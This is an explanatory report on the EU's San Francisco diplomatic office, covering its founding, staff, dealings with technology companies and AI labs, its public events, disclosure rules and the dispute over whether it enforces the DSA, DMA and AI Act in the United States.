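# The European Union's San Francisco office and its dealings with technology companies and California lawmakers

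## What is the EU's San Francisco office, and why was it opened?

The European Union Office in San Francisco is a small diplomatic post whose staff explain EU technology law on the US West Coast and report to Brussels on what companies, researchers and lawmakers there are doing. It opened on 1 September 2022 as a branch of the EU Delegation to the United States in Washington, the EU's equivalent of an embassy. The delegation is part of the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service. Much of the confusion about what the office is arises because its head, Gerard de Graaf, came from a different institution, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces the rules on the largest online platforms.

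### The decision to open it

The EEAS's opening-day press release, *EU opens new Office in San Francisco to reinforce its Digital Diplomacy* (2022), traces the office to two events. At a summit in Brussels in June 2021, President Joe Biden and the EU's leaders promised closer cooperation on technology. On 18 July 2022, the Council of the European Union (2022), where ministers of the member states meet, adopted conclusions on "digital diplomacy". The ministers wanted digital policy to become a core part of EU foreign policy, and a dedicated office in San Francisco was among the actions they listed. The EEAS reuses the press release's sentence about the two events on the office's web page but misdates the conclusions to July 2021.

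The ministers seem to have endorsed a plan that was already under way. In spring 2022 the law firm Wilson Sonsini told its clients, in *EU to Open San Francisco Office to Advance Its Digital Regulation Agenda*, that recruitment had begun. But the details were still unsettled after the ministers' vote. An internal note to the EU's foreign policy chief, dated 26 July 2022, contained only a "draft concept" of the office's scope and tasks, five weeks before the office opened. The note became public through Margarida da Silva's request for documents, *San Francisco office* (2022). The office was formally inaugurated on 22 June 2023, according to the EEAS's *More from the EU Office in San Francisco* (2024).

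The EU officially explains the office in terms of shared democratic values. Outside observers in 2022 focused more on its timing, because two large EU laws on online platforms were about to take effect and most of the companies they would bind were based in or near the Bay Area. Wilson Sonsini described the office as a base for diplomacy and lobbying around those laws. The tech industry association CCIA, whose members included Google, Amazon and Facebook, viewed the office fairly favorably. Its Europe head told Feingold, in *Why the European Union is opening a Silicon Valley 'embassy'*, that the office would help companies understand the upcoming regulation.

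De Graaf gave more practical reasons in *From Westphalia to San Francisco*, an interview with the EU-funded cyber-diplomacy project EU Cyber Direct. California is more than 9,000 kilometres and nine time zones from Brussels, so the working day in one place starts as it ends in the other. He said that people on the West Coast look towards the Pacific and rarely think about the EU, and that if nobody explains European rules to them, they fall back on caricatures, such as the belief that Europe regulates because it cannot compete. He called the office a pilot that the EU might repeat in the technology centres of India or China if it worked.

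Accounts differ on whether the EU had an office in the area before. Wilson Sonsini called the 2022 office the "first representative office on Californian soil", and Flaherty's *EU opens Silicon Valley office to take on US tech* called it the EU's first in Silicon Valley. But CNBC's August 2023 interview with de Graaf, which survives in Newsio's repost, *This Dutchman moved to San Francisco a year ago*, describes him as "resurrecting" an office and places the EU's last formal presence in the area in the 1990s. CNBC's version is more believable because de Graaf complained in the interview that somebody of "infinite wisdom" had pulled the EU out just as Silicon Valley was taking off. He was well placed to know, having joined the Commission in 1991 and worked in its Washington delegation from 1997 to 2001. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, cannot have run the earlier office, since it began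 work only around the start of 2011. The 2022 office is therefore the EEAS's first on the West Coast. EU Cyber Direct also calls it the EU's first diplomatic office focused on technology, though it is not the first European one.

### Whom the office answers to

In its opening press release, the EEAS put the office under the authority of the EU delegation in Washington, "in close coordination with Headquarters in Brussels" and in partnership with the member states' consulates in the Bay Area. According to a later EEAS vacancy notice, *Office Support Agent (San Francisco office of the Delegation)* (2025), the Head of Delegation in Washington has authority over the staff, and the head of the San Francisco office supervises them directly. The delegation is under the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs, who runs the EEAS and is also a vice-president of the Commission.

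Many people mistakenly describe the EU's San Francisco office as the Commission's. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ did so in the headline of its report on the opening, *European Commission opens tech office in San Francisco*. The mistake is easy to make because a Commission spokesperson explained the office's purpose to the press in 2022, and Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, inaugurated it. Both de Graaf and his deputy also came from DG CONNECT (also written DG CNECT), the Commission department for digital policy.

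At least one post in San Francisco belongs to that department. The European Commission's *Job Description Form* (2024) for an AI policy officer there has a DG CNECT position number. The officer works under the head of the San Francisco office but supports DG CNECT, especially the AI Office, the Brussels unit that supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models.

The Commission itself has treated the office as belonging to the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. In *San Francisco Office*, Stolton, a Politico journalist, asked the Commission for all papers on the plan. Its Secretariat-General passed the request to the EEAS, saying that the EEAS was in charge of the documents. In August 2026, an EEAS vacancy notice in Washington, *Policy Officer (Digital Transformation) in the Trade Section* (2026), still referred to "the Delegation's Office in San Francisco". "The Commission's office" is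 therefore an imprecise name, although the senior staff and much of the subject matter do come from the Commission.

### What the EU set it up to do

On the office's page the EEAS gives it three purposes. It is to explain EU policies and promote understanding between the EU and the US on technology, to support "transatlantic alignment and governance based on shared democratic values", and to collect views from local stakeholders to feed into EU policymaking. Five activities follow from these:

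- meeting policymakers, academics, civil society groups and companies in the digital and green sectors on the West Coast;
- reporting to the EU institutions on technological trends and on policy ideas in the United States, above all on the West Coast;
- organising and joining events that explain how the EU promotes and regulates the digital economy, such as the office's own "Brussels to the Bay" series;
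- giving detailed updates on how European technology rules are progressing, and on the thinking behind them;
- putting people from the EU and the Bay Area in touch, especially for visits.

The written mandate therefore includes influence in both directions. The third purpose lets Californian interests, including companies, reach EU lawmakers through the office. The same page also commits the office to promoting EU standards, regulations and "governance models", which goes well beyond explaining them. De Graaf has always denied that the mandate extends to enforcement. He also saw an audience beyond the companies, and told EU Cyber Direct about the respect he met among state legislators in Sacramento.

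Some of the early work was not on the list. De Graaf told Wanat (2023), in *Meet the man tasked with opening Silicon Valley to European tech*, that he wanted to connect European startups with Californian investors, who invest larger sums than European investors do. His team had already run a trial programme for several companies backed by the European Innovation Council, the EU's startup investment body, and he said all of them had found funding. He conceded that such help could backfire if the best startups moved to the United States.

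### People, premises and money

De Graaf is Dutch and studied economic geography in Amsterdam and European economics and law in Leuven. According to his official EEAS biography, *Gerard de Graaf*, he worked for the Benelux Economic Union and the Schengen secretariat before joining the Commission. There he worked in the departments for research and for the internal market, in the Secretariat-General, and finally as a director in DG CONNECT, where he was responsible for the two platform laws he would soon explain to the companies. His title in San Francisco is Senior Envoy for Digital to the US and head of the office.

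Joanna Smolinska, his deputy since the first day, is Polish and had spent 15 years at the Commission, where she too worked on both platform laws. *Joanna Smolinska*, her profile at the business school INSEAD, lists her subjects as AI policy, content moderation and digital markets. It also lists fellowships at the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, and at the University of California, Berkeley.

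De Graaf was still in charge in May 2026, when he spoke at a flag-raising at San Francisco City Hall, according to the EEAS's *Europe Day 2026 in San Francisco* (2026). The EEAS's *President of the European Parliament Roberta Metsola in San Francisco* (2026) reports that he later opened a discussion with her during her visit. The office's own page carries news of that visit and also names him as head, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because it still refers to his "recent appointment" nearly four years on.

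The team started very small and has grown. In autumn 2022, da Silva cited press reports of between two and four officials. Wanat counted five people in March 2023, and in June 2025 the EEAS advertised a place in "a team of seven", including administrative staff. That is small for a post that covers the world's largest technology companies, but larger than the equivalent staff in Washington, where the EEAS says one diplomat and two locally hired staff cover digital and technology policy.

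The office began as a tenant of the Irish Consulate. The EEAS described this arrangement as initial, but it seems to have lasted. In 2023, CNBC reported that de Graaf worked on the 23rd floor of a downtown building. The 2025 vacancy notice mentions "co-location management", and in May 2026 the office's address was Suite 2300 at 1 Post Street.

The EEAS has not made the office's cost public. In 2022, Da Silva asked it for the office's mandate, budget and rules for dealing with lobbyists. Officials identified a single document, the July 2022 note with the draft concept, and released it with parts blacked out, arguing that full disclosure could harm the EU's international relations. She appealed, arguing that an office already at work must have produced a final list of tasks and a budget, and that it dealt mainly with companies and hardly with foreign governments. The website that hosts the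 exchange lists the request as refused. The pay scale for the 2025 support job was $53,000 to $63,000 a year, but this doesn't indicate the office's total cost.

### The laws the office explains

The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online services handle content their users post. It applies to hosting companies, social networks, marketplaces and search engines that serve people in the EU, wherever they are based. Hosting services and platforms must act on notices of illegal content and give users reasons when they remove something. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have the heaviest duties. They must assess and reduce the risks their services create, give certain researchers access to data, and let users adjust how recommendations work. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The law began to apply to the first group of very large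 services in late August 2023 and to everyone else on 17 February 2024.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law for "gatekeepers", companies so large that other businesses cannot easily reach customers without them. The Commission designates gatekeepers mainly by their number of users and their turnover or market value. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above rivals' products, must let users remove preinstalled apps, and must open some of its services to competitors' products. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches. The DMA started to apply on 2 May 2023, and the first gatekeepers had to comply by March 2024.

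The AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to companies that put AI on the EU market and organisations that use it at work. It bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring or credit scoring, and requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of the training data and respect copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for breaches by makers of general-purpose models, whichever is higher. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, with the Commission able to enforce those duties from August 2026. The high-risk rules were also due in August 2026, but that year the EU's legislators postponed them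 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### The Trade and Technology Council

The office also supported the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, created at the 2021 summit, in which American cabinet members and European commissioners met to coordinate policy. Its first meeting, in Pittsburgh in 2021, dealt with export controls, the screening of foreign investment and semiconductor supplies, RTÉ reported. The second, in Paris in May 2022, covered technical standards, ways to measure the trustworthiness of AI, and the governance of online platforms. De Graaf, who had co-chaired two of the council's working groups, told EU Cyber Direct that the San Francisco office helped by spreading knowledge and finding the right people for the talks, for instance on protecting children online. He most valued the personal familiarity between officials,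 who learned whom to call "to avoid surprises".

The Trade and Technology Council held its sixth ministerial meeting in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024, and there is no public record of a seventh. Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. In August 2026, Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, described a "generational trust deficit" between Brussels and Washington. He attributed it more to Trump's failed attempt to annex Greenland earlier that year than to disputes over technology, and noted that the two sides were drawing closer on AI governance and children's safety online. The San Francisco office still lists advancing the council's work among the aims on its page.

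## What contact has the office had with technology companies and AI labs?

The office's staff routinely meet technology companies, but the evidence for this comes mostly from de Graaf's comments to journalists. When the date, the executive and some of the conversation are known, the meeting nearly always involved a visiting EU politician. The clearest case of regular contact by the office's own staff is with the chipmaker Nvidia rather than an AI lab.

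### De Graaf's account

A few weeks after arriving, de Graaf told MLex in an interview that he wanted to talk to the companies' leaders directly rather than through their lobbyists and lawyers in Brussels (*EU's Silicon Valley envoy seeks to build new relationship with Big Tech*, 2022). His main reason was that rebuilding software takes time. To comply with the DMA, Apple might have to let iPhone users install apps from outside its App Store while still protecting their security and privacy, and its engineers would need to know early what the law required. He thought it would be too late to start that conversation when the rules took effect, about a year later.

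He told MLex that the companies had given their views while the EU was writing the two platform laws, and that "we are in compliance mode". He did not offer to renegotiate the laws. He described only one occasion of contact with the companies, a recent visit by Roberto Viola, the head of DG CONNECT, which he called a chance to clear up misunderstandings with company leaders. He did not name the companies.

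De Graaf also wanted contacts at the venture capital firms on Sand Hill Road, partly because their partners sit on the boards of companies that the EU would be regulating. He was open to the Commission recruiting people from the big technology companies to move to Brussels and help enforce the new laws, though he doubted that its salaries would tempt many.

In the August 2023 CNBC interview that Newsio reposted, he said he had spent much of his first year discussing regulation, competition and generative AI with executives, policy teams and technologists at the major companies. His team met Nvidia and its policy staff "quite regularly" and learned from them how the chip market was developing and which industries were moving fastest on AI. He also said that one social media platform, which he would not name, had been asked about monitoring disinformation before Poland's election that October.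 It replied that it had one person in the region, which he found "not entirely reassuring". The anecdote suggests that EU officials were asking companies how ready they were, as well as explaining the law to them.

### Breton's tour in June 2023

EU politicians were visiting Silicon Valley before the office opened. Silicon Republic reported in 2022 that members of the European Parliament had recently travelled to the United States to discuss digital policy with Google, Meta, Apple, Airbnb, eBay, PayPal and Uber.

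The best-documented visit is Thierry Breton's trip to inaugurate the office. Flaherty listed planned meetings with the chief executives of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and with Google and Meta. Breton met Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI on 23 June, and he and the two companies talked about the meetings afterwards. Press coverage of the trip does not confirm that he saw Nvidia, Anthropic or Google. The planned Nvidia meeting was to be about the Chips Act, the EU's programme to expand semiconductor manufacturing, according to Chan (2023), in *Europe just stress-tested Twitter and found it wanting*.

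In May, before his meeting with Breton, Altman threatened to leave Europe if the AI Act proved too hard to comply with. Breton replied that the rules were not negotiable. EU officials then told Reuters to expect a working session on how to implement the law, including a detailed discussion of datasets (*EU's Breton to discuss AI rules with OpenAI CEO in June*).

Both sides were friendly in public. Altman said he agreed with the EU's approach to AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg, Altman Offer Support for EU Regulation of AI* (2023). The Decoder's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman support EU AI* reported that Altman also supported watermarking to make AI-generated content traceable, and that Breton posted that he looked forward to discussing it further. Breton announced that he and Zuckerberg were "aligned" on the AI Act's risk-based approach.

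Breton was also promoting an "AI Pact", a set of voluntary commitments for companies to make before the AI Act took effect. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, supported the pact's objectives but said the company needed to study the details, according to Gulf News' *Zuckerberg, Altman offer support for EU regulation of AI*.

These statements contain little about what the companies wanted from the law. On 20 June, three days before Altman met Breton, Perrigo reported for TIME that OpenAI had been lobbying to weaken the AI Act while Altman toured the world calling for regulation (*OpenAI allegedly lobbied EU*, 2023). One of its aims was to stop the EU from classing its tools as "high-risk".

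### The test at Twitter

On the same trip, Breton reviewed a voluntary "stress test" of how well Twitter could comply with the DSA, which would bind the largest platforms two months later. The EU was offering a test to every large platform, and Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, had agreed to one the previous December. Most of the test, a mock exercise at Twitter's San Francisco headquarters, took place on 21 June with EU officials present. Chan reported that it covered protecting children and detecting and reducing risks such as disinformation, in both normal and extreme situations. The Next Web's *EU plants flag in Silicon Valley ahead of big tech crackdown* (2023) adds Russian propaganda and criminal activity to the subjects.

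The next day Breton discussed the results with Linda Yaccarino, Twitter's chief executive, in person and with Musk by video. According to Axios' *New EU laws pose a test for Twitter and other U.S. platforms* (2023), Musk repeatedly brought up "community notes", the feature that lets users attach corrections to posts, and Twitter cited internal figures showing that people shared posts with such notes less. Breton said that Twitter was taking the exercise seriously but that "work needs to continue". He would not say how Twitter had done, because the test had no pass mark, and EU officials left it to the company to publish any results.

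None of the reporters said the San Francisco office took part in the test. The Commission also did not need an office nearby to run one. Table.Media's *DSA stress test* (2023) reported that the Commission tested TikTok in the same way in Dublin in July. Zuckerberg also agreed that month to a test of Meta's systems.

A delegation from the European Parliament's legal affairs committee was in Silicon Valley in the same week as Breton, and AI rules were among its subjects, according to Table.Media's *Breton promotes European way of AI in California* (2023). On 14 July 2023, the Bay Area Council, a local business association, hosted Didier Reynders, then the justice commissioner. He discussed the proposed AI Act and transatlantic data transfers with privacy and policy staff from leading technology companies, according to the council's *Forum Highlights U.S.-EU Cooperation on AI, other Tech Issues*.

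### Visits in 2025 and 2026

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, met technology executives in San Francisco in May 2025. The Irish Times' *Is Michael McGrath the EU's Big Tech whisperer?* (2026) called the trip a "blitz" of conversations but did not name the companies. The office's web page and archive list no event with her, so the office's role in the visit is unknown.

Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, followed in March 2026. BingX's *EU's Antitrust Chief to Meet Pichai, Zuckerberg, Altman and Jassy*, which relays a Reuters report, lists meetings with the heads of Google, Meta and OpenAI, then one with Amazon's head the next day. Ribera was examining competition across the AI industry, from training data and cloud computing to chatbots, and the Commission was already investigating Google and Meta. The report does not mention the office.

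Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice and consumer protection, came in April 2026. In a television interview posted on Dailymotion, he confirmed that he had met Altman and said they had discussed AI's effects on the economy and democracy, deepfakes, sexual images made without consent, and the protection of children. When asked what Altman wanted from him, McGrath spoke about the industry in general, saying that companies wanted stable rules that applied in the same way in all 27 countries. According to minutes described by The Irish Times, Apple and Meta both used their meetings with him to complain about EU digital rules, including some for which Virkkunen was responsible.

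The office's documented role in McGrath's trip was hosting his public conversation with James Dempsey, a technology lawyer, on 15 April. According to the EEAS, McGrath presented the EU's plans to simplify its rules there, including "targeted GDPR clarifications for AI", meaning changes to Europe's data protection law.

Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament, visited from 26 to 28 May 2026 (a heading on the office's page wrongly gives the year as 2025). The office hosted a private roundtable for her with senior European business leaders, then a town hall on its premises for about 100 European founders, investors and professionals. She also met senior executives of large American technology companies, whom the EEAS did not name.

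The office probably also arranged some of the company meetings on these trips. According to the EEAS's 2025 vacancy notice, the support agent's tasks include drawing up programmes for visitors from Brussels, including "meetings with relevant interlocutors". But there is no public evidence of who set up any particular meeting.

### The "Brussels to the Bay" events

The office's public events are easier to trace. The EEAS archive lists ten "Brussels to the Bay" sessions between April 2023 and November 2024. Three were about AI, three about democracy, elections and children's safety online, and one each about the DMA, cybersecurity, clean technology and EU-US relations. At least five more have followed, including one each on AI, the DMA and cybersecurity, and the conversations with McGrath and Metsola. The total may be higher, because the archive leaves out at least one session.

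The AI sessions have drawn mainly on officials and academics:

- **April 2023, "AI Governance in the World".** The office held it with a research centre at Berkeley's law school. A panel compared what the EU, the United States and California were doing, according to Open Source Initiative's *Things I learned at Brussels to the Bay*, a participant's account.
- **December 2023, "The EU AI Act".** The archive gives only the title and date.
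- **March 2024, information session on the AI Office.** This was a separate event outside the series, and here too the archive names no speakers.
- **November 2024, "The State of International AI Governance and Safety".** It followed the first meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes, held in San Francisco that week. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, were among the speakers in the EEAS's *Brussels to the Bay* announcement.
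- **"Building and Governing the AI Frontier", a later session.** The EEAS lists Yoshua Bengio of the research institute Mila, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, Lauro Langosco of the AI Office, Paula Goldman of the software company Salesforce, and Pushkar Apte of the semiconductor association SEMI.

None of these named speakers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Staff from those companies may have spoken at other sessions or sat in the audience, but there is no evidence that the office has had anyone from an AI lab speak in the series. The company on the panel at the office's January 2026 session on the DMA was Yelp, which has long criticized how Google treats rivals in search results.

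### From the companies to Brussels

The office is supposed to collect local views "to feed EU policymaking". At least some of its meetings should have written records, because the EEAS vacancy notice says its support agent compiles briefings, prepares short minutes and files documents. But none of the office's reports to Brussels is public, so it is very hard to show that a company changed an EU rule by talking to de Graaf's team.

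The AI Act is the most plausible place to look, since the EU was still negotiating it during the office's first 15 months. De Graaf told CNBC in August 2023 that six months earlier policymakers had mostly worried about a handful of rich companies, but that powerful models were now available free of charge, which made regulation harder. He had been asking researchers at Stanford and other universities how to make language models more transparent and what data companies could give lawmakers. The final law included documentation duties for developers, but the European Parliament had already voted for such duties in June, and de Graaf's sources on this point were academics.

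The companies' direct lobbying in Brussels is much better documented. Henning's document request, *Documents related to 31.05.2023 meeting with OpenAI*, shows that OpenAI met members of the cabinet (personal staff) of Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, on 31 May 2023. On 4 October 2023, Google discussed the AI Act and the DSA with two members of Breton's cabinet. The Commission released its report of the meeting in response to another request, *2023-10-04 Google Meeting* (2024).

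Fortune's March 2025 report on the dispute over the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also did not mention the San Francisco office. The AI Office oversaw the code in 2025 to spell out how developers should comply with the AI Act. The third draft let developers choose whether to assess the risks of large-scale discrimination and threats to democracy. Lawmakers who had negotiated the act protested that these assessments were mandatory. According to Fortune, they feared the Commission was giving way to the Trump administration and to American technology companies, which had stepped up their lobbying.

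In November 2025, the Commission proposed simplifying its digital laws, including the AI Act. In his Dailymotion interview five months later, McGrath said that the Commission's reforms took account of some of the companies' criticisms, and that some of these had perhaps been fair. He did not say how the criticisms had reached Brussels, and companies had many ways to deliver them other than through the San Francisco office.

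Emails that The Irish Times obtained show one of those ways, in which Meta took a complaint to a commissioner without needing the EU's San Francisco office. In January 2026, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief lobbyist, met McGrath at the World Economic Forum and complained about EU rules that would make batteries in smart glasses easier to replace. Kaplan then thanked him for being willing to pass the complaint on to the Commission's environment department, and McGrath asked for a note on the details.

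The town hall with Metsola is the clearest public example of the office gathering local opinion for an EU leader. Many participants, who were building companies rather than representing the large platforms, told her that European companies struggled to find finance and to expand across 27 national markets. Before the town hall, McGrath had already proposed the EU's main answer to these problems, a single form of company called "EU Inc." that would be valid throughout the EU.

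### What the EU has to disclose

There is no public log of the office's meetings with companies. Since 2014 the Commission has required commissioners, their cabinets and its directors-general to publish their meetings with lobbyists, and in 2025 it extended the requirement to all its managers. Journalists can therefore count McGrath's meetings and compare them with Virkkunen's. These rules do not appear to cover the office, because it belongs to the EEAS rather than the Commission.

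The EEAS has made this distinction less clear. In *EU Office in San Francisco Meetings with Big Tech companies* (Runci), a requester asked the EEAS for all documents on the office's meetings since 15 October 2024 with Meta, Google, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, X and several lobby groups. The EEAS closed the request and passed it to the Commission, because the matter fell to "the European Commission's section of the EU Office". The public page for the request shows no reply from the Commission. If the Commission is responsible for the meetings, it is harder to see why its publication rules should not apply to whoever leads that section.

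Earlier requests did not produce records of company meetings either. Stolton (2022) asked only about the plans for the office, and the EEAS checked twice whether he still wanted the papers before replying. When da Silva received a single document in 2022, she asked whether the office therefore had no guidance on dealing with lobbyists. Officials said they had forwarded her question, but she had no clear answer when she filed her appeal.

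Da Silva had more success with the Commission itself, which partly granted her request for DG CONNECT's minutes and correspondence with OpenAI (*Exchanges with OpenAI*). According to a European Commission privacy statement, only EU citizens and people and organisations based in the EU have the right to make such requests. Senator Ted Cruz therefore could not rely on that right when he demanded records of the office's meetings in an August 2023 letter to de Graaf, available on the Senate Commerce Committee's website.

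## Does the office enforce EU law on American soil?

EU law gives the San Francisco office no power to open a case, demand information under threat of a fine or punish a company, and there is no public evidence that it has done any of these things. The accusation that it enforces EU law rests on two facts. The office helps companies comply with laws that the Commission enforces, and its two most senior officials came from the department that does much of the enforcing.

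### Ted Cruz's accusation

In his letter to de Graaf dated 22 August 2023, Senator Cruz wrote that the EU appeared to have opened the office mainly as a "regulatory enforcement bureau on U.S. soil" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2023). His evidence was circumstantial. The office opened six weeks after the EU's governments approved the DMA and about a month before they approved the DSA. Cruz inferred that the EU had not needed a West Coast office for "transatlantic technological cooperation" until it began regulating American technology companies.

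The dates are even closer than he suggested, because ministers gave the DMA final approval on 18 July 2022, the same day they endorsed the San Francisco office. But the inference is weaker if the EU had an earlier office in the area in the 1990s.

Cruz also called de Graaf the "chief architect and head cheerleader" of the two laws, and complained that the EU was recruiting young enthusiasts for tech regulation rather than experienced diplomats. He noted that the office had held a briefing on the DMA within about two months of opening, and he objected to its reported meetings with state lawmakers. His best evidence was a remark de Graaf made to Euractiv in July 2022, that the EU's "role is to try and facilitate the implementation and the compliance", which Cruz thought revealed the office's real purpose.

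One would also expect all of this from an office set up to explain the laws. Cruz cited no acts of enforcement, and there was very little to enforce yet. The DSA began to bind the largest platforms three days after he wrote, and the Commission named the first DMA gatekeepers on 6 September 2023, the day after his deadline for a reply.

Cruz asked what the office had done to further the two laws. He wanted the name and title of every federal official, state official and company representative its staff had met since it opened, with the date and purpose of each meeting. He also asked for all of its correspondence with companies and American officials about seven EU measures, including the AI Act and the GDPR. The EU does not publish a log of the office's meetings, and full answers would have provided one. But Cruz was then the committee's senior minority member and could not issue a subpoena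 on his own, and diplomats are generally immune from subpoenas. It is unclear whether the EU replied.

### De Graaf's denials

De Graaf had denied the charge almost a year before Cruz made it. "We are not here to police. We are not here to enforce," he told MLex in September 2022, adding that the office would not issue fines. Techzine's *EU's Silicon Valley outpost braces for wave of lawsuits from big tech*, which summarises an interview he gave Bloomberg soon afterwards, reports that he did not plan to be a "policeman on the ground", but that one of his main tasks would be to help companies with questions about complying with the DMA and DSA. He later told EU Cyber Direct that the office was "not a sheriff outpost".

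The staffing figures support his account. He told MLex that about 100 people in Brussels would work on enforcing the two laws, compared with four in his own office at the time.

He was less careful to distinguish the roles when he spoke, and an executive could easily have thought that the San Francisco office was part of the regulator. In the same MLex interview, he said that potential gatekeepers would need to send "us" their user numbers and market values, though the law requires them to send these to the Commission. He also asked what kind of relationship the companies wanted "with the regulator", and said that "from our side" it should be constructive.

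De Graaf also told EU Cyber Direct that the office would support the departments that enforce the laws, but he did not explain how. As an example of what the office was learning, he said that during the technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023, most of the big companies told it and officials in Brussels that they would protect their safety and security teams from job cuts as far as possible. Investigators would want to know this, since a platform that cuts those teams may struggle to meet its DSA duties. The companies spoke to the office one at a time because they don't like to talk in front of competitors.

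### Who can open a case and impose a fine

The Commission is the main enforcer of the DSA for the largest platforms and search engines. It can request information, interview people who consent, open formal proceedings and inspect a company's premises. If it suspects a breach, it sends the company preliminary findings, lets it see the file and reply, and then decides whether to impose a fine. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. National regulators supervise smaller services, and a company normally answers to the regulator of the EU country where it has its main establishment.

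The Commission is also the only body that can find a gatekeeper in breach of the DMA and fine it. De Graaf told EU Cyber Direct that DG CONNECT enforces the DSA and shares enforcement of the DMA with the competition department. National competition authorities can investigate possible DMA breaches, but they pass their findings to the Commission.

Under the AI Act, the Commission has sole power over the developers of general-purpose models and exercises most of it through the AI Office. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents and test a model, itself or through outside experts, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can then order the developer to fix a problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market, and can impose fines.

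None of the three laws gives any of these powers to the EEAS or to an EU delegation, and the Commission can use them without anyone in California. The DSA, for example, requires a company with no establishment in the EU to appoint a legal representative there, who can receive the Commission's decisions. An inspection in California, however, would require American consent under international law.

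The diplomats are not completely separate from the Commission, however. Under the 2010 decision that set up the EEAS, the Commission can give delegations instructions on matters within its own powers. The San Francisco office's AI policy officer also supports the AI Office. The AI Office could not yet fine anyone when the Commission advertised the officer's post in 2024, but it is now an enforcement body. The job description does not give the officer any of the AI Office's powers.

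### Where help with compliance ends

The clearest difference between the office's outreach and enforcement is whether a company risks a penalty by refusing to cooperate. A company can decline a meeting with de Graaf or ignore his explanation of the DMA without legal consequence. But if it gives false information in reply to a formal DSA request, the Commission can fine it up to 1% of its annual turnover, even if its service otherwise complies with the law.

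But talking to companies is also part of how the EU enforces these laws. A gatekeeper can ask the Commission whether its plans for complying with the DMA are good enough, and the Commission can respond with a binding decision on what the company must do. In March 2025 the Commission used this power to tell Apple how to make iPhones work better with other companies' devices. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before formally demanding information. These talks are part of the Commission's own procedures, and a conversation with the San Francisco office does not replace them.

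The EU's contact with platforms before the European elections of June 2024 is the hardest case to classify. De Graaf cited it to Euronews as an example of how being in California had made a difference. He said "we spoke with the platforms at the highest level" to remind them to act responsibly, and he thought the visits might have helped.

He may have been thinking of Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the Commission, who met TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, in California less than two weeks before the vote. *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a report by the House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff, quotes emails and notes about the meeting. TikTok asked beforehand whether Jourová wanted to discuss preparations for only the European elections or also the American one, and the Commission answered "both".

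The committee treats this as interference in the US presidential election, which goes further than the evidence it quotes from the meeting. In that evidence, Jourová worried about "fringe parties" on TikTok and praised the company's work under the EU's codes on disinformation and hate speech, but did not mention the American vote. She also indicated that she did not know the details of the Commission's investigations.

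Still, the meeting went beyond explaining the law. In the month before the vote, Commission officials opened meetings with the platforms by warning that the Commission was "actively monitoring" them and would take enforcement action if necessary. After that, a request from a Commission vice-president would have been hard to treat as friendly advice. The meeting is the closest thing in the public evidence to EU regulatory pressure on American soil, and the pressure came from a visiting politician. The committee's account does not mention the San Francisco office, and de Graaf's "we" could mean his own staff or the EU in general.

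### The case against X

De Graaf also told Euronews in June 2024 that the Commission's DSA investigations "could take months, but not years". The Commission had opened the first formal investigation, against X (formerly Twitter), in December 2023, after sending the company a request for information that October. It issued preliminary findings in July 2024 and its decision on 5 December 2025, almost two years after opening the case and about 18 months after de Graaf's forecast.

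He was right about how the case might end, though. He had said that the Commission might proceed with only one or two of its complaints to avoid delaying a decision. In the end it fined X €120 million over three issues and continued to investigate how X handled illegal content and disinformation. The House Judiciary Committee breaks the fine down as follows:

- **€45 million for the blue checkmarks.** Twitter had given them to notable accounts whose identity it had verified, but X sold them to subscribers. The Commission found this deceptive.
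- **€35 million for the advertising archive.** The Commission found it too hard to search, partly because X delivered results as a spreadsheet and did not let users search by every required detail.
- **€40 million for restricting researchers' access to data.** Among other things, X had turned down researchers based outside the EU.

There is no evidence that the San Francisco office played any part in the case. The 2023 stress test at Twitter's headquarters was voluntary and took place before the law applied to the company. In the committee's summary, X directs its complaints about the procedure at the Commission. X said its lawyers had only five days to examine more than 3,800 confidential documents, on computers that did not work, while Commission staff watched them.

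X also alleged that the Commission had relied on notes from informal interviews and meetings rather than sworn testimony. The committee does not report who attended those meetings or where they took place, and nothing connects them with San Francisco. But if notes of informal conversations can end up in a case file, companies have a reason to be careful about what they tell de Graaf's staff, even though his office cannot fine them.

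De Graaf's poor forecast is only weak evidence that he was not close to the investigation, because officials working on a case can also be too optimistic about when it will end.

### The office in the later dispute over the DSA

The House Judiciary Committee (2025) published its first report on the DSA in July 2025 and its second in February 2026. Its main argument is about the law's effects rather than where EU officials work. Platforms tend to have one set of content rules worldwide, so the committee believes that pressure from Brussels changes what Americans can post. Its best evidence is a 2023 internal TikTok document that gives DSA compliance as the "primary motivation" for a round of changes to the company's global rules.

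House Judiciary Democrats had already disputed the general argument in *Debunking Republicans' Misleading Report on the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA)*, their response to the first report. They said that the DSA does not require any company to change its global rules and that platforms can apply separate rules in Europe. Whichever side is right, European law could affect American users this way without an EU office in California.

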